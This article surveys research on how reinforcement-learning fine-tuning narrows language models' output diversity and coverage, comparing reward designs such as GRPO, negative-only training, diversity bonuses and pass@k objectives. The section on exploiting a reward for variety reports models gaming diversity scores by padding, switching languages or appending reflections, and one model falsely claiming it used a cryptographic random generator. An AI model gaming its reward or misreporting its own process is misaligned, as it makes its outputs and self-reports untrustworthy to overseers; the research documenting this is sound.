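Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that GRPO and similar methods lose diversity because their objective favors keeping a single solution. They start with an objective that adds an entropy bonus of strength α to the reward. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). Ordinary GRPO has no such bonus, so they let α go to zero and find that all the probability goes to the single response with the highest reward.

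The last step holds only if there is a single best response. If ten correct responses all get a reward of 1, the formula gives them equal probabilities at every value of α, so the objective does not favor collapsing to one of them.

The argument holds for graded rewards, but losing the worse of two routes isn't a failure in itself. The danger is that the policy settles on a mediocre route before it finds a good one.

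Li and colleagues' remedy adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled responses, the loss computes target shares from the rewards and pulls the policy's relative preference among the responses towards those shares. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and an α of 1, the targets are about 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%. Two correct responses have the same target even if the policy strongly prefers one of them. The loss therefore counteracts the tendency of common solutions to become more common, but it can't bring back a solution that no longer appears in any group.

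On ten kinds of hard optimisation problem, such as finding short routes, the model's answers reached 43.9% of the quality of a strong solver's solutions with the added loss and 40.1% with plain GRPO. On problems presented as images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Better exploration is a plausible cause of the improvement, but the score measures quality rather than variety, so a policy that always gave the same excellent route would score higher than one that gave a hundred different decent routes.

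Language models used as judges can also give tied scores. If a judge checks five yes-or-no criteria, all responses that satisfy the five get the same score, and the reward behaves much like a binary one among good responses. If the developer averages many ratings on a ten-point scale, ties become rare and the reward resembles a learned preference score. Two judge-based rewards could therefore affect diversity quite differently, depending on how finely they grade the best responses. This prediction follows from the formula for the best policy and has yet to be tested by measuring diversity.

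### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

A reward can also be based on the probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this reward on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. It used two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of prompts with long answers, one of which consisted of proofs.

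The simplest version uses the probability of the right answer as the reward. Suppose a piece of reasoning leads to the right answer 30% of the time. A binary reward would be 1 for 30% of sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while the probability reward is always 0.3. The averages are equal, so the two rewards favour the same policies. The probability reward only removes the randomness of sampling an answer, so it should narrow the policy about as much as a binary reward, except where noise in the updates causes the loss of rare solutions.

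The logarithm of the probability behaves differently. Hold the model's answering step fixed and consider only its choice of reasoning. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives a piece of reasoning z a probability proportional to

base(z) × p(z)^(1/β)

where p(z) is the probability of the reference answer after z. At β = 1, this is exactly the base model conditioned on reaching the right answer, so all reasoning that can lead there keeps its proper share. At β = 0.05, the exponent is 20. If one argument reaches the answer with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.01, the policy then favours the first by a factor of about a million, on top of any preference in the base model. With the plain probability as the reward, the factor would be only 1.2.

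On hard problems, a logarithmic reward with a weak penalty should therefore concentrate the policy on its most promising reasoning. The same sensitivity makes the reward useful for long answers. If each token of a 200-token reference answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. No practical training run could learn from differences between rewards that small, but the logarithm is about −139 and changes noticeably when the reasoning improves. As expected, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that binary and plain probability rewards failed on long answers, while the logarithmic reward did about as well as supervised fine-tuning.

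On short answers, the logarithmic reward matched or beat the binary one in accuracy and gave much lower perplexity, meaning that the trained model assigned much higher probability to the reference answers. Binary and plain probability rewards left perplexity much higher than supervised fine-tuning did. Perplexity doesn't measure diversity, but a model with good accuracy and very high perplexity must be giving some correct answers almost no probability.

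An example shows why perplexity could matter for coverage. Two models both solve 60% of problems almost every time. On the remaining 40%, the first gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the second gives it one in a million. Their single-sample accuracies are nearly the same, at 62% and 60%. With 32 attempts, the first model's coverage is 92% and the second's is still 60%. Their perplexities per answer would be about 3 and 250. The logarithmic reward's better perplexity is therefore an encouraging but indirect sign for coverage. Perplexity also gets worse when a model writes a correct answer in a different form from the reference.

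JEPO, a group version of the logarithmic reward, penalizes varied reasoning less because it averages the answer's probabilities over a group of four attempts before taking the logarithm. Suppose the reasoning in one attempt gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.01 each. The group reward is −1.46, which is higher than the −2.30 for four safe attempts at 0.1 each. Taking the four logarithms first and then averaging them reverses the ranking, with −3.48 for the mixed group and −2.30 for the safe one. The order of these two steps can therefore determine whether failed attempts outweigh a successful one.

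The logarithmic reward also shortened the reasoning in every experiment. The reasoning later became longer again when the answers were short, but stayed very short when they were long. From then on, training with long answers was largely equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, and there was hardly any reasoning left for the reward to narrow.

Some rewards use only the model's confidence in its own output, without a checker or a reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that such rewards tend to end in diversity collapse or in high scores without real improvement. The collapse has the same explanation as the effect of typicality bias. Rewarding responses that are already probable acts like lowering the temperature, whether or not the most likely response is correct.

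### The measurements side by side

Experiments on preference rewards have mostly measured diversity, while those on verifiable rewards have mostly measured coverage. The Olmo 3 study includes both, but its coverage figures stop at 16 attempts, and with so few attempts a policy that has lost rare solutions can still score higher than its base model. For Olmo 3, the table gives embedding distance across fifteen tasks, as a share of the pretrained model's, and pass@16 on algebra problems from MATH. Dashes mark missing values.

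| Reward | Model before this training | Diversity | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference reward | OPT, 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | Embedding distance on one post: 0.45 → 0.06 | – | Kirk and colleagues |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised | 62% → 39% | 83.2% → 81.6% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Verifiable rewards | Olmo 3 Instruct, after DPO | 39% → 34% | 81.6% → 81.2% | Karouzos and colleagues |
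| Verifiable rewards | Olmo 3 Think, after DPO | 34% → 38% | 78.2% → 78.8% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Olmo 3, pretrained | 100% → 95% | 75.6% → 79.2% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Code | Olmo 3, pretrained | 100% → 88% | 75.6% → 80.8% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Instruction following | Olmo 3, pretrained | 100% → 99% | 75.6% → 77.4% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| General | Olmo 3, pretrained | 100% → 87% | 75.6% → 79.6% | Karouzos and colleagues |
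| Correct final answer, 0 or 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | – | pass@256 on MATH-500: 96.2% → 93.0% | Chen, Zheng and colleagues |
| Share of tests passed | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Entropy fell | pass@128 on CodeContests: 54.1% → 51.6% | Bagirov and colleagues |
| All tests passed, 0 or 1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | – | pass@128 on CodeContests: 54.1% → 22.7% | Bagirov and colleagues |
| Probability of the reference answer | Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 | – | – | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
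| Logarithm of that probability | Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 | – | – | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |

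## Does it matter whether correct answers are reinforced or wrong ones penalised?

A verifiable reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalising wrong answers alone preserved coverage at 256 attempts, while reinforcing correct answers alone reduced it. Later experiments on other models found the same difference in entropy, but training those models with penalties alone often went badly.

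### One update on four answers

Suppose a model chooses among four answers to a problem, of which A and B are correct. When training reinforces a sampled answer, that answer's softmax score rises by η(1 − π), where η is the step size and π is the answer's probability. Every other answer's score falls by η times its own probability. A penalty reverses all these changes. With η = 0.1, a single update gives these probabilities, in per cent:

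| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.00 | 10.00 | 30.00 | 10.00 |
| Reinforce A | 51.80 | 9.76 | 28.69 | 9.76 |
| Reinforce B | 48.77 | 11.22 | 29.85 | 10.15 |
| Penalise C | 52.18 | 10.03 | 27.77 | 10.03 |
| Penalise D | 51.17 | 9.83 | 30.10 | 8.90 |

Reinforcing A lowers the probability of the wrong answers, but also of B, which is just as correct. Penalising C raises the probability of all three other answers. Zhu and colleagues argue that this preserves diversity because the freed probability goes to the other answers in proportion to the probability each already had.

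That proportionality applies to the scores, and the softmax exaggerates it. A gets about 98% of the probability that C loses, rather than the 71% a proportional split would give it. Penalising the rarer wrong answer, D, lowers B's probability and slightly raises C's. A penalty therefore doesn't always protect a rare correct answer.

### Why the two halves can differ at all

The probability of being right and the probability of being wrong add up to 1, so raising the first and lowering the second are the same goal. The average update is also the same. Whether training only reinforces correct answers or only penalises wrong ones, averaging over the answers the model would sample raises A by about 0.8 percentage points, lowers C by about 0.7 and D by about 0.1, and leaves B almost unchanged. The analysis by Zhu and colleagues follows one sample at a time, so it doesn't show that the averages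 match. Any difference in diversity must come from the randomness of sampling or from details such as clipping, averaging over response length and reusing the same samples for several updates.

Problems that the model already solves are one likely source of the diversity lost in positive-only training. Suppose the model always answers a problem correctly, half the time by algebra and half the time by geometry. Eight samples split evenly between the methods only 27% of the time. Otherwise, positive-only training raises the probability of whichever method came up more often. These random shifts accumulate, and they shrink as one method approaches certainty, so the policy tends to stay there. Negative-only training makes no update on such a problem because there is no wrong answer to penalise, and GRPO makes none either.

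Zhu and colleagues did not subtract the average reward in their one-sided runs, because doing so would have cancelled every update, so the positive-only runs kept training on solved problems. On problems that the model always gets wrong, only the penalties produce updates, and these are noise that averages to zero.

### The original experiment

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight responses per problem. The one-sided runs used only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. A weighted variant, W-REINFORCE, used both but multiplied the reward for correct responses by 0.1. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent:

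| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Positive only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

On MATH, positive-only training lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and the model was already worse than the base model with four samples. Negative-only training, which never reinforces a correct response, raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did. This is plausible because positive-only and negative-only training both aim to make correct responses more likely.

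At 256 samples, negative-only training only equals the base model on MATH and AMC23, and its lead on AIME 2025 is two problems out of thirty, although Zhu and colleagues write that it improves on the base model at every k up to 256. These results are good evidence that the training preserved the base model's coverage, but weak evidence of any increase. Its pass@1 was 0.3 to 0.8 points lower than GRPO's.

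Entropy on the test problems followed the same order. It stayed close to the base model's level in the negative-only run and fell quickly in the positive-only run, with GRPO and PPO in between. The positive-only run also had the largest share of training problems on which all eight responses were correct. This fits the explanation based on solved problems, though no run tested it separately.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long reasoning trace, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with the trace turned off. Negative-only training and GRPO both brought it close to the level it reaches with the trace on. On MATH, negative-only training scored 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO, so penalties alone had no advantage over GRPO here. Positive-only training did not improve the model and clearly lowered its coverage on MATH and AMC23.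 In the conference version of the paper, they add Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and make the same claim for it.

Negative-only training reportedly gets noticeably worse if it continues for hundreds of steps, while the weighted variant does not. A small amount of positive reinforcement may therefore be necessary for stable training.

### Other models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the one-sided runs on three models and compared the results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty, lets token probabilities rise further in one update and skips groups whose responses all get the same reward. All the new runs lasted 300 steps and used a different set of mathematics problems from the original runs.

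| Model | Positive only | Negative only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | Reward rises, but less than with DAPO | Reward rises, but less than with DAPO; pass@32 similar to DAPO's |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, pretrained | Model learns to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuates and the output becomes garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on another model's reasoning | Performance falls | Performance falls |

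On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this barely contradicts the original result. Tang and colleagues tested only up to 32 samples, and in the earlier experiment negative-only training led GRPO by less than two points at 32 samples on each of the three test sets. The other two models challenge the original result more strongly, because on them neither reinforcing correct answers nor penalising wrong ones worked alone.

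Zhu and colleagues suggest that their approach suits models with a strong prior, which already give good solutions a high probability. This could explain the failure on Qwen3-8B-Base, but not on the distilled model, which gets about 95% on MATH-500 after ordinary GRPO. Training length may also be a reason, since Zhu and colleagues themselves saw a decline over hundreds of steps. Tang and colleagues also split each batch into sixteen updates instead of the original experiment's four, so the later updates used samples from a more outdated policy.

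Penalties lower the probability of some tokens without specifying what should replace them. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to this, because irrelevant tokens start to appear after likely ones have been penalised enough. Wrong solutions also share many tokens with correct ones, unlike the four separate answers in the example. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that the likelihood of correct responses sometimes barely rises, or even falls, during GRPO training.

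Training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that negative samples widen this gap, and that giving them more weight widens it further. A large gap can make training collapse.

The effect on entropy did carry over. Positive-only training reduced entropy quickly and shortened the responses, while negative-only training kept it higher and lengthened them. Tang and colleagues also measured the share of word sequences in the new responses that had never appeared earlier in training. It was highest with negative-only training, followed by DAPO and then positive-only training. They call this "discovery", but nonsense would also score highly, just as it gets a low Self-BLEU.

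### Questions without a single correct answer

A graded reward has no natural boundary between correct and wrong. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a response as positive if its reward was at least the average for its group of four responses, and as negative otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese sets of medical questions, RJUA and CMD. The reward combined a format check, word overlap with a reference answer, a neural network's rating of relevance to that answer, and an AI judge's rating of the reasoning.

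Entropy again fell with positive-only training and rose with negative-only training. The results for quality depend on the measure. Each cell gives word overlap with the reference, then the AI judge's rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | RJUA | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.312 / 0.744 | 0.186 / 0.649 |
| Positive only | 0.293 / 0.738 | 0.147 / 0.783 |
| Negative only | 0.327 / 0.702 | 0.194 / 0.544 |

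Negative-only training had the highest overlap on both sets and the lowest rating from the judge. On CMD, its rating was 0.239 below that of positive-only training, a much larger shortfall than in the mathematical experiments.

Closeness to one reference answer doesn't measure how much a model's responses differ from each other, although Zeng and colleagues take the higher overlap as a sign of greater diversity. Their best-of-8 results on RJUA are a better test. After both positive-only and negative-only training, choosing the best of eight responses raised word overlap by 0.034 compared with taking a single response. By this measure, the extra entropy didn't make repeated sampling more useful. The weighted variant gained slightly more, 0.044.

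Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. Zeng and colleagues report GRPO's overlap on RJUA as 0.312 in one comparison and 0.301 in another with the same weights. Negative-only training leads GRPO by only 0.015.

### How much weight should correct answers get?

The weighted variant has held up better than penalties alone. Tang and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of GRPO and DAPO, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, a set of science questions and a set of programming problems:

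| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 60.1% | 60.9% |

The variant was ahead on all three models, including the two on which negative-only training failed. Its lead over DAPO was only about one point, and Tang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its results on these same benchmarks. These figures measure single-sample accuracy, so they don't show whether the variant preserves coverage on the two newer models. In the overtraining experiments of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the variant, labelled W-RF and used with a weight of 0.3, reduced the drop in pass@256 but didn't eliminate it.

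Studies have not agreed on the best weight. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 without reporting a search. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results when correct responses had half the weight of wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues found that a ratio of one to five worked best on RJUA, but the same search on CMD showed no clear best ratio. Their method, EAPO, adjusts the weight during training, lowering it when entropy falls below its initial level and raising it when entropy rises above that level. Averaged over four scores on RJUA, EAPO reached 0.664, compared with 0.662 for negative-only training and 0.661 for the weighted variant. These differences are too small to establish an advantage.

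The effect on entropy depends on the probability of the sampled tokens as well as the sign of the reward. Tang and colleagues found that reinforcing unlikely tokens more strongly in correct responses raised entropy, while penalising unlikely tokens more strongly in wrong responses lowered it. The covariance account of entropy predicts both results.

Their method, A3PO, uses this by initially doubling the weight of unlikely tokens in correct responses and likely tokens in wrong ones, then returning the weights to normal over 200 steps. It raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 4.6 points over DAPO on the three models. If that result holds up, choosing which tokens to reinforce or penalise may matter more than choosing whether to train on correct or wrong responses.

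## Can the reward ask for variety, or for best-of-n success?

Developers can try to prevent narrowing by changing the reward. They can give a response extra reward for differing from the others in its group, as the similarity penalty and the curiosity bonus did in the RLHF experiments. This targets variety and may or may not improve coverage. They can also reward a group of responses for its best member, which trains the model directly for repeated sampling. This best-of-n reward targets coverage, and it has no term for variety when the underlying reward is 0 or 1. Almost all the evidence on both methods comes from the people who proposed them.

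### Rewarding different wording

Literary translation suits a reward for varied wording because a sentence from a novel has many good translations. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-14B to translate books between English and Turkish and between English and German. After supervised fine-tuning, they used GRPO with eight translations per sentence, no KL penalty and this reward:

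0.3 × BLEU + 0.4 × COMET + 0.2 × diversity + 0.1 × length penalty

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and COMET is a neural network's rating of translation quality. In one version of the reward, the diversity score is 1 minus the translation's average BLEU overlap with each of the others in its group, so it acts as a Self-BLEU penalty. The other version uses a leave-one-out score:

0.5 + 5 × [D(whole group) − D(group without this translation)]

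D is the distinct-n score for 2-grams, and the leave-one-out score can't go below 0 or above 1.

For the three Saturday suggestions, "take a walk in the park", "take a run in the park" and "bake the bread in the oven", the Self-BLEU version with n-grams up to 2 gives scores of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.74. The leave-one-out version gives 0, 0 and 0.67. The walk gets the lowest possible score because removing it would raise D from 0.73 to 0.90. Both versions give the bread the highest score, but its lead over the others is larger in the leave-one-out version.

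If all eight translations are identical, they get the same diversity score, so GRPO has no sample to favor over the others. Diversity rewards can therefore slow the loss of variety, but they can't reverse it once every sample in a group is the same.

To isolate the effect of the Self-BLEU reward, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör repeated the training with the diversity score fixed at zero. Each cell gives the result without the diversity reward, then with it:

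| Direction | BLEU | COMET | Vocabulary (MTLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 21.6 → 21.1 | 0.806 → 0.806 | 128 → 145 |
| German to English | 28.5 → 27.6 | 0.792 → 0.789 | 114 → 127 |
| English to German | 20.8 → 19.7 | 0.777 → 0.778 | 173 → 193 |
| English to Turkish | 10.3 → 9.0 | 0.805 → 0.805 | 916 → 1,086 |

MTLD is the average length of a stretch of text before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. It rose by 12% to 19%, while BLEU fell by about a point and COMET hardly changed.

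However, MTLD doesn't measure what the reward encouraged. The reward compared eight translations of one sentence, but the evaluation used a single translation of each sentence, made by always picking the most probable token. The result shows a richer vocabulary across a whole text, but not whether repeated samples of one sentence became more varied, and coverage was not tested.

The Turkish vocabulary scores are also erratic. Two runs without a diversity reward had MTLDs of 916 and 202, even though the balance between the other terms was almost the same. With diversity weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the scores were 133, 1,086 and 182. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller but more consistent gains in the other three directions are better evidence.

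### Rewarding different meanings

A paraphrase can earn a reward for new wording without containing a new idea. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, instead use a trained classifier that judges whether two responses mean the same thing. Their method, Darling, gives each response this reward:

quality × (share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning)

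Suppose a group contains two versions of one joke, each with a quality of 0.9, and two other jokes with qualities of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version differs from two of the other three responses, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two jokes differ from all three, so their rewards stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The joke with a quality of 0.7 now has the highest reward. Darling subtracts the group's average, which gives advantages of +0.05, +0.05, +0.15 and −0.25. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't then divide by the standard deviation, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this division magnified small, noisy differences between learned rewards.

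Darling can also update the model when every response is correct. If five of eight correct solutions use algebra and three use geometry, the rewards are 3/7 for algebra and 5/7 for geometry. The algebra solutions get an advantage of about −0.11 and the geometry solutions about +0.18. GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward would produce no update from this group.

For open-ended tasks, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A learned reward model scored quality. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares each response with one from GPT-4-turbo and corrects for length. The last column gives the number of responses with different meanings per prompt on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that invite varied answers:

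| Model | Training | Win rate | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

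GRPO removed more than half of the smaller model's variety, and Darling kept all of it. The fairest baseline is GRPO without the division, which Darling also omits. By that comparison, the diversity term accounts for less than half of the gain in win rate but nearly all of the gain in variety.

The test of variety wasn't independent of the training. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Darling's classifier on the same human judgements as the classifier that NoveltyBench uses to count different responses. If both classifiers make the same mistakes, a model could learn to exploit those mistakes and still score well on the test. The gain in win rate doesn't have this problem.

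For mathematics, they trained two pretrained Qwen3 models with a 0-or-1 reward for the final answer. A second classifier judged whether two solutions used different strategies. It agreed with a larger language model's judgements on 89% of 200 held-out pairs, though no person checked those judgements. The table gives pass@1, then pass@128, averaged over four sets of competition problems, in per cent:

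| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 14.3 / 50.2 | 19.3 / 55.3 |
| GRPO | 23.4 / 53.4 | 32.2 / 60.0 |
| Darling | 26.9 / 61.0 | 36.1 / 70.2 |

Darling had higher accuracy and coverage than GRPO on both models. For the larger model, its lead in pass@1 is 3.9 points when calculated from the scores on the four sets, but 1.9 points in the paper's text.

Three of the four sets have only 30 problems each, so a few problems can produce large percentage differences. On the fourth, OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, GRPO lowered pass@128 from 71.1% to 70.4% on the smaller model and from 73.8% to 71.6% on the larger one, while Darling raised it to 74.4% and 76.4%. Darling therefore expanded the pretrained models' coverage, though by less than the averages suggest.

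### How models exploit a reward for variety

Any measure of difference can reward unwanted changes. In early experiments with the translation reward, the model made its translations much longer, because longer texts contain more distinct n-grams. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör responded by adding the length penalty, −|ln(length / reference length)|, which can't go below −2. A translation twice or half as long as the human one gets −0.69. With the weights above, the penalty for doubling the length subtracts 0.07 from the total reward, so doubling increases the total only if it raises the diversity score by at least 0.35. If the diversity score had a weight of 0.6, a rise of 0.12 would be enough.

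They also tested a weight of 0.6 for Turkish, and BLEU fell from 9.0 to 3.3 and COMET from 0.805 to 0.766, because the model chose unusual words that overlapped little with its other translations. The length penalty couldn't prevent this, since unusual wording isn't necessarily longer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the model gamed the reward differently when they replaced Darling's classifier with a measure of diversity based on 4-grams, the share of a response's 4-grams that appeared in no other response. On math problems, the model learned to write in other languages or to add reflections after its final answer. In one example, it discussed what it had learned, suggested similar problems and rated the difficulty of the question.

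If a correct solution has 200 4-grams, of which 40 are unique, its diversity is 0.2. Adding a reflection with another 200 unique 4-grams raises the diversity to 0.6 and triples the reward, while the final answer stays correct. With this reward, Qwen3-4B's pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. Its average pass@128 was slightly higher than GRPO's (54.5% against 53.4%), but its pass@128 on OlympiadBench was lower (67.5% against 70.4%).

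The 4-gram reward did much better on open-ended prompts. Its win rate was 53.8%, close to Darling's, but it produced only 3.59 different responses per prompt. Irrelevant text can lower a learned quality score, but it doesn't affect a check of the final answer.

A classifier of meaning is harder to satisfy with odd wording, but Darling's published examples still contain some padding alongside real variety. One prompt asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each time with a list of unwanted reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two Bellroy responses as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. When another prompt asked for a number, the trained model gave three different numbers in four attempts and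 falsely claimed to have used a cryptographic random number generator.

How developers combine quality and diversity scores determines how much reward a poor response can get. Suppose one response has a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.3, and another has a quality of 0.2 and a diversity of 1. A weighted sum, with 0.4 on quality and 0.6 on diversity, gives them rewards of 0.54 and 0.68, so the poor response gets more. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0.27 and 0.20, which favors the good response. If quality is scored as 0 or 1, multiplication gives every wrong response zero reward, however unusual it is.

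Multiplying the quality score by the diversity score weakens the reward for correct answers on problems with only one sensible answer. If seven of eight responses give the same correct solution and the eighth is wrong, each correct response differs from only one of the other seven and gets a reward of 1/7. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers therefore shrinks as the model gets better at the problem. Adding the two scores after putting them on the same scale worked almost as well as multiplying them on the smaller Llama model, with a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 different responses.

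DivPO, an earlier method, instead uses a quality threshold to separate good responses from poor ones, then trains the model to prefer the most unusual good response over the least unusual poor one. In the comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the smaller model trained with DivPO produced 4.34 different responses per prompt, but its win rate was 43.5%, lower than with GRPO.

### Giving rare correct responses more weight

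Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) lets only correct responses compete for the diversity reward. Lochab and colleagues designed it to counter the drift towards solutions that are already common. It maximises

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the total probability of correct responses, q is the policy's distribution among them, and u is the uniform distribution over them. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the second term. Any policy that always gives a correct response maximises the first term, but the second term is zero only if all the correct responses are equally likely.

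In training, UCPO changes how GRPO divides the positive advantage among the n correct responses in a group. Each gets this share of the total:

(1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/πᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/πⱼ)

where πᵢ is the probability of response i under the policy. Suppose a group has five correct responses: four copies of solution X, which has a probability of 0.4, and one of solution Y, which has a probability of 0.1. GRPO would give each of them the same advantage, say 1. With τ = 0.5, UCPO gives each copy of X about 0.81 and Y 1.75. The total is still 5, and the wrong responses keep their usual penalty. At τ = 1, X and Y would each receive half of the total.

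This example treats X and Y as single texts, but a language model can write the same solution in many ways. Lochab and colleagues define a solution in their theory as a cluster of responses that share a strategy, while the update uses the probabilities of individual responses. An ordinary proof in unusual words therefore counts as rare. If two 500-token solutions have average log-probabilities per token of −0.30 and −0.31, the second is about 150 times less likely as a whole, so the formula would give it more than 99% of the share that depends on rarity, even if both use the same method.

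Giving every correct text equal probability would not be desirable either. Long correct texts greatly outnumber short ones, so the policy would almost always write long, padded solutions. In practice, a moderate τ and limits on response length keep training far from that outcome.

Lochab and colleagues checked whether UCPO increased variety in the mathematics as well as the wording. The share of mathematical expressions found in only one correct solution averaged 0.215 with UCPO, compared with 0.182 for GRPO. The largest gain was on AIME, from 0.150 to 0.218, and the smallest on OlympiadBench, from 0.208 to 0.228. This is better evidence of different methods than a fall in word overlap would be, though a model can also produce different expressions by renaming variables or adding unnecessary steps.

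### Rewarding the best of k responses

A best-of-n reward treats a group as successful if any member succeeds. The quantity to maximise is therefore coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × (gradient of p)

Ordinary training on a 0-or-1 reward follows the gradient of p. The best-of-k version multiplies it by a weight that depends only on p. At k = 8, the weight is:

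| Probability of success, p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 |

The new objective therefore moves effort from problems that the model often solves to those it rarely solves. This might help because, according to *POPE* (2026), problems that already yield rewards compete with new ones for updates in ordinary training. *POPE* calls this competition ray interference and tests pass@k training as a possible remedy.

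For any one problem, the update points in the same direction as before, so it doesn't favour variety among correct solutions. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* that a smart policy would produce k different candidates. But the policy draws each candidate independently, so it can't make the second one different from the first.

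Rewarding best-of-n success can still produce variety indirectly when a model can't tell which method a problem needs. Suppose 60% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 40% only with geometry. For a single attempt, the best policy is always to use algebra, which gives a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 0.6. To maximise pass@8, the model should use algebra about 51% of the time. Pass@8 then rises to 0.996, but pass@1 falls to 0.50. This helps a user who can check eight answers but harms one who takes the first answer.

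With a graded reward, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. Unlike pass@k, it favours variation in the scores. If one policy always writes programs that pass half the tests, and another writes programs that pass all or none with equal probability, both have an average reward of 0.5. At k = 8, the first has a max@k of 0.5 and the second 0.996.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates this with a policy that chooses a number x and receives a reward of x² if x is at most 1 and zero otherwise. The policy's choices vary randomly around an average that training can move. As k increases, the best average moves closer to 1, because a sample above 1 does little harm if another lands just below 1.

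### From the objective to an update

A training run doesn't know p, so it has to estimate the gradient from a group of sampled responses. Walder and Karkhanis do this by considering every possible set of k responses from a group of n. In the version that they mainly use, a response gets credit for each set in which it raises the maximum. With a 0-or-1 reward and c correct responses in the group, this gives each correct response

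C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all sets in which it is the only correct member. Wrong responses get zero.

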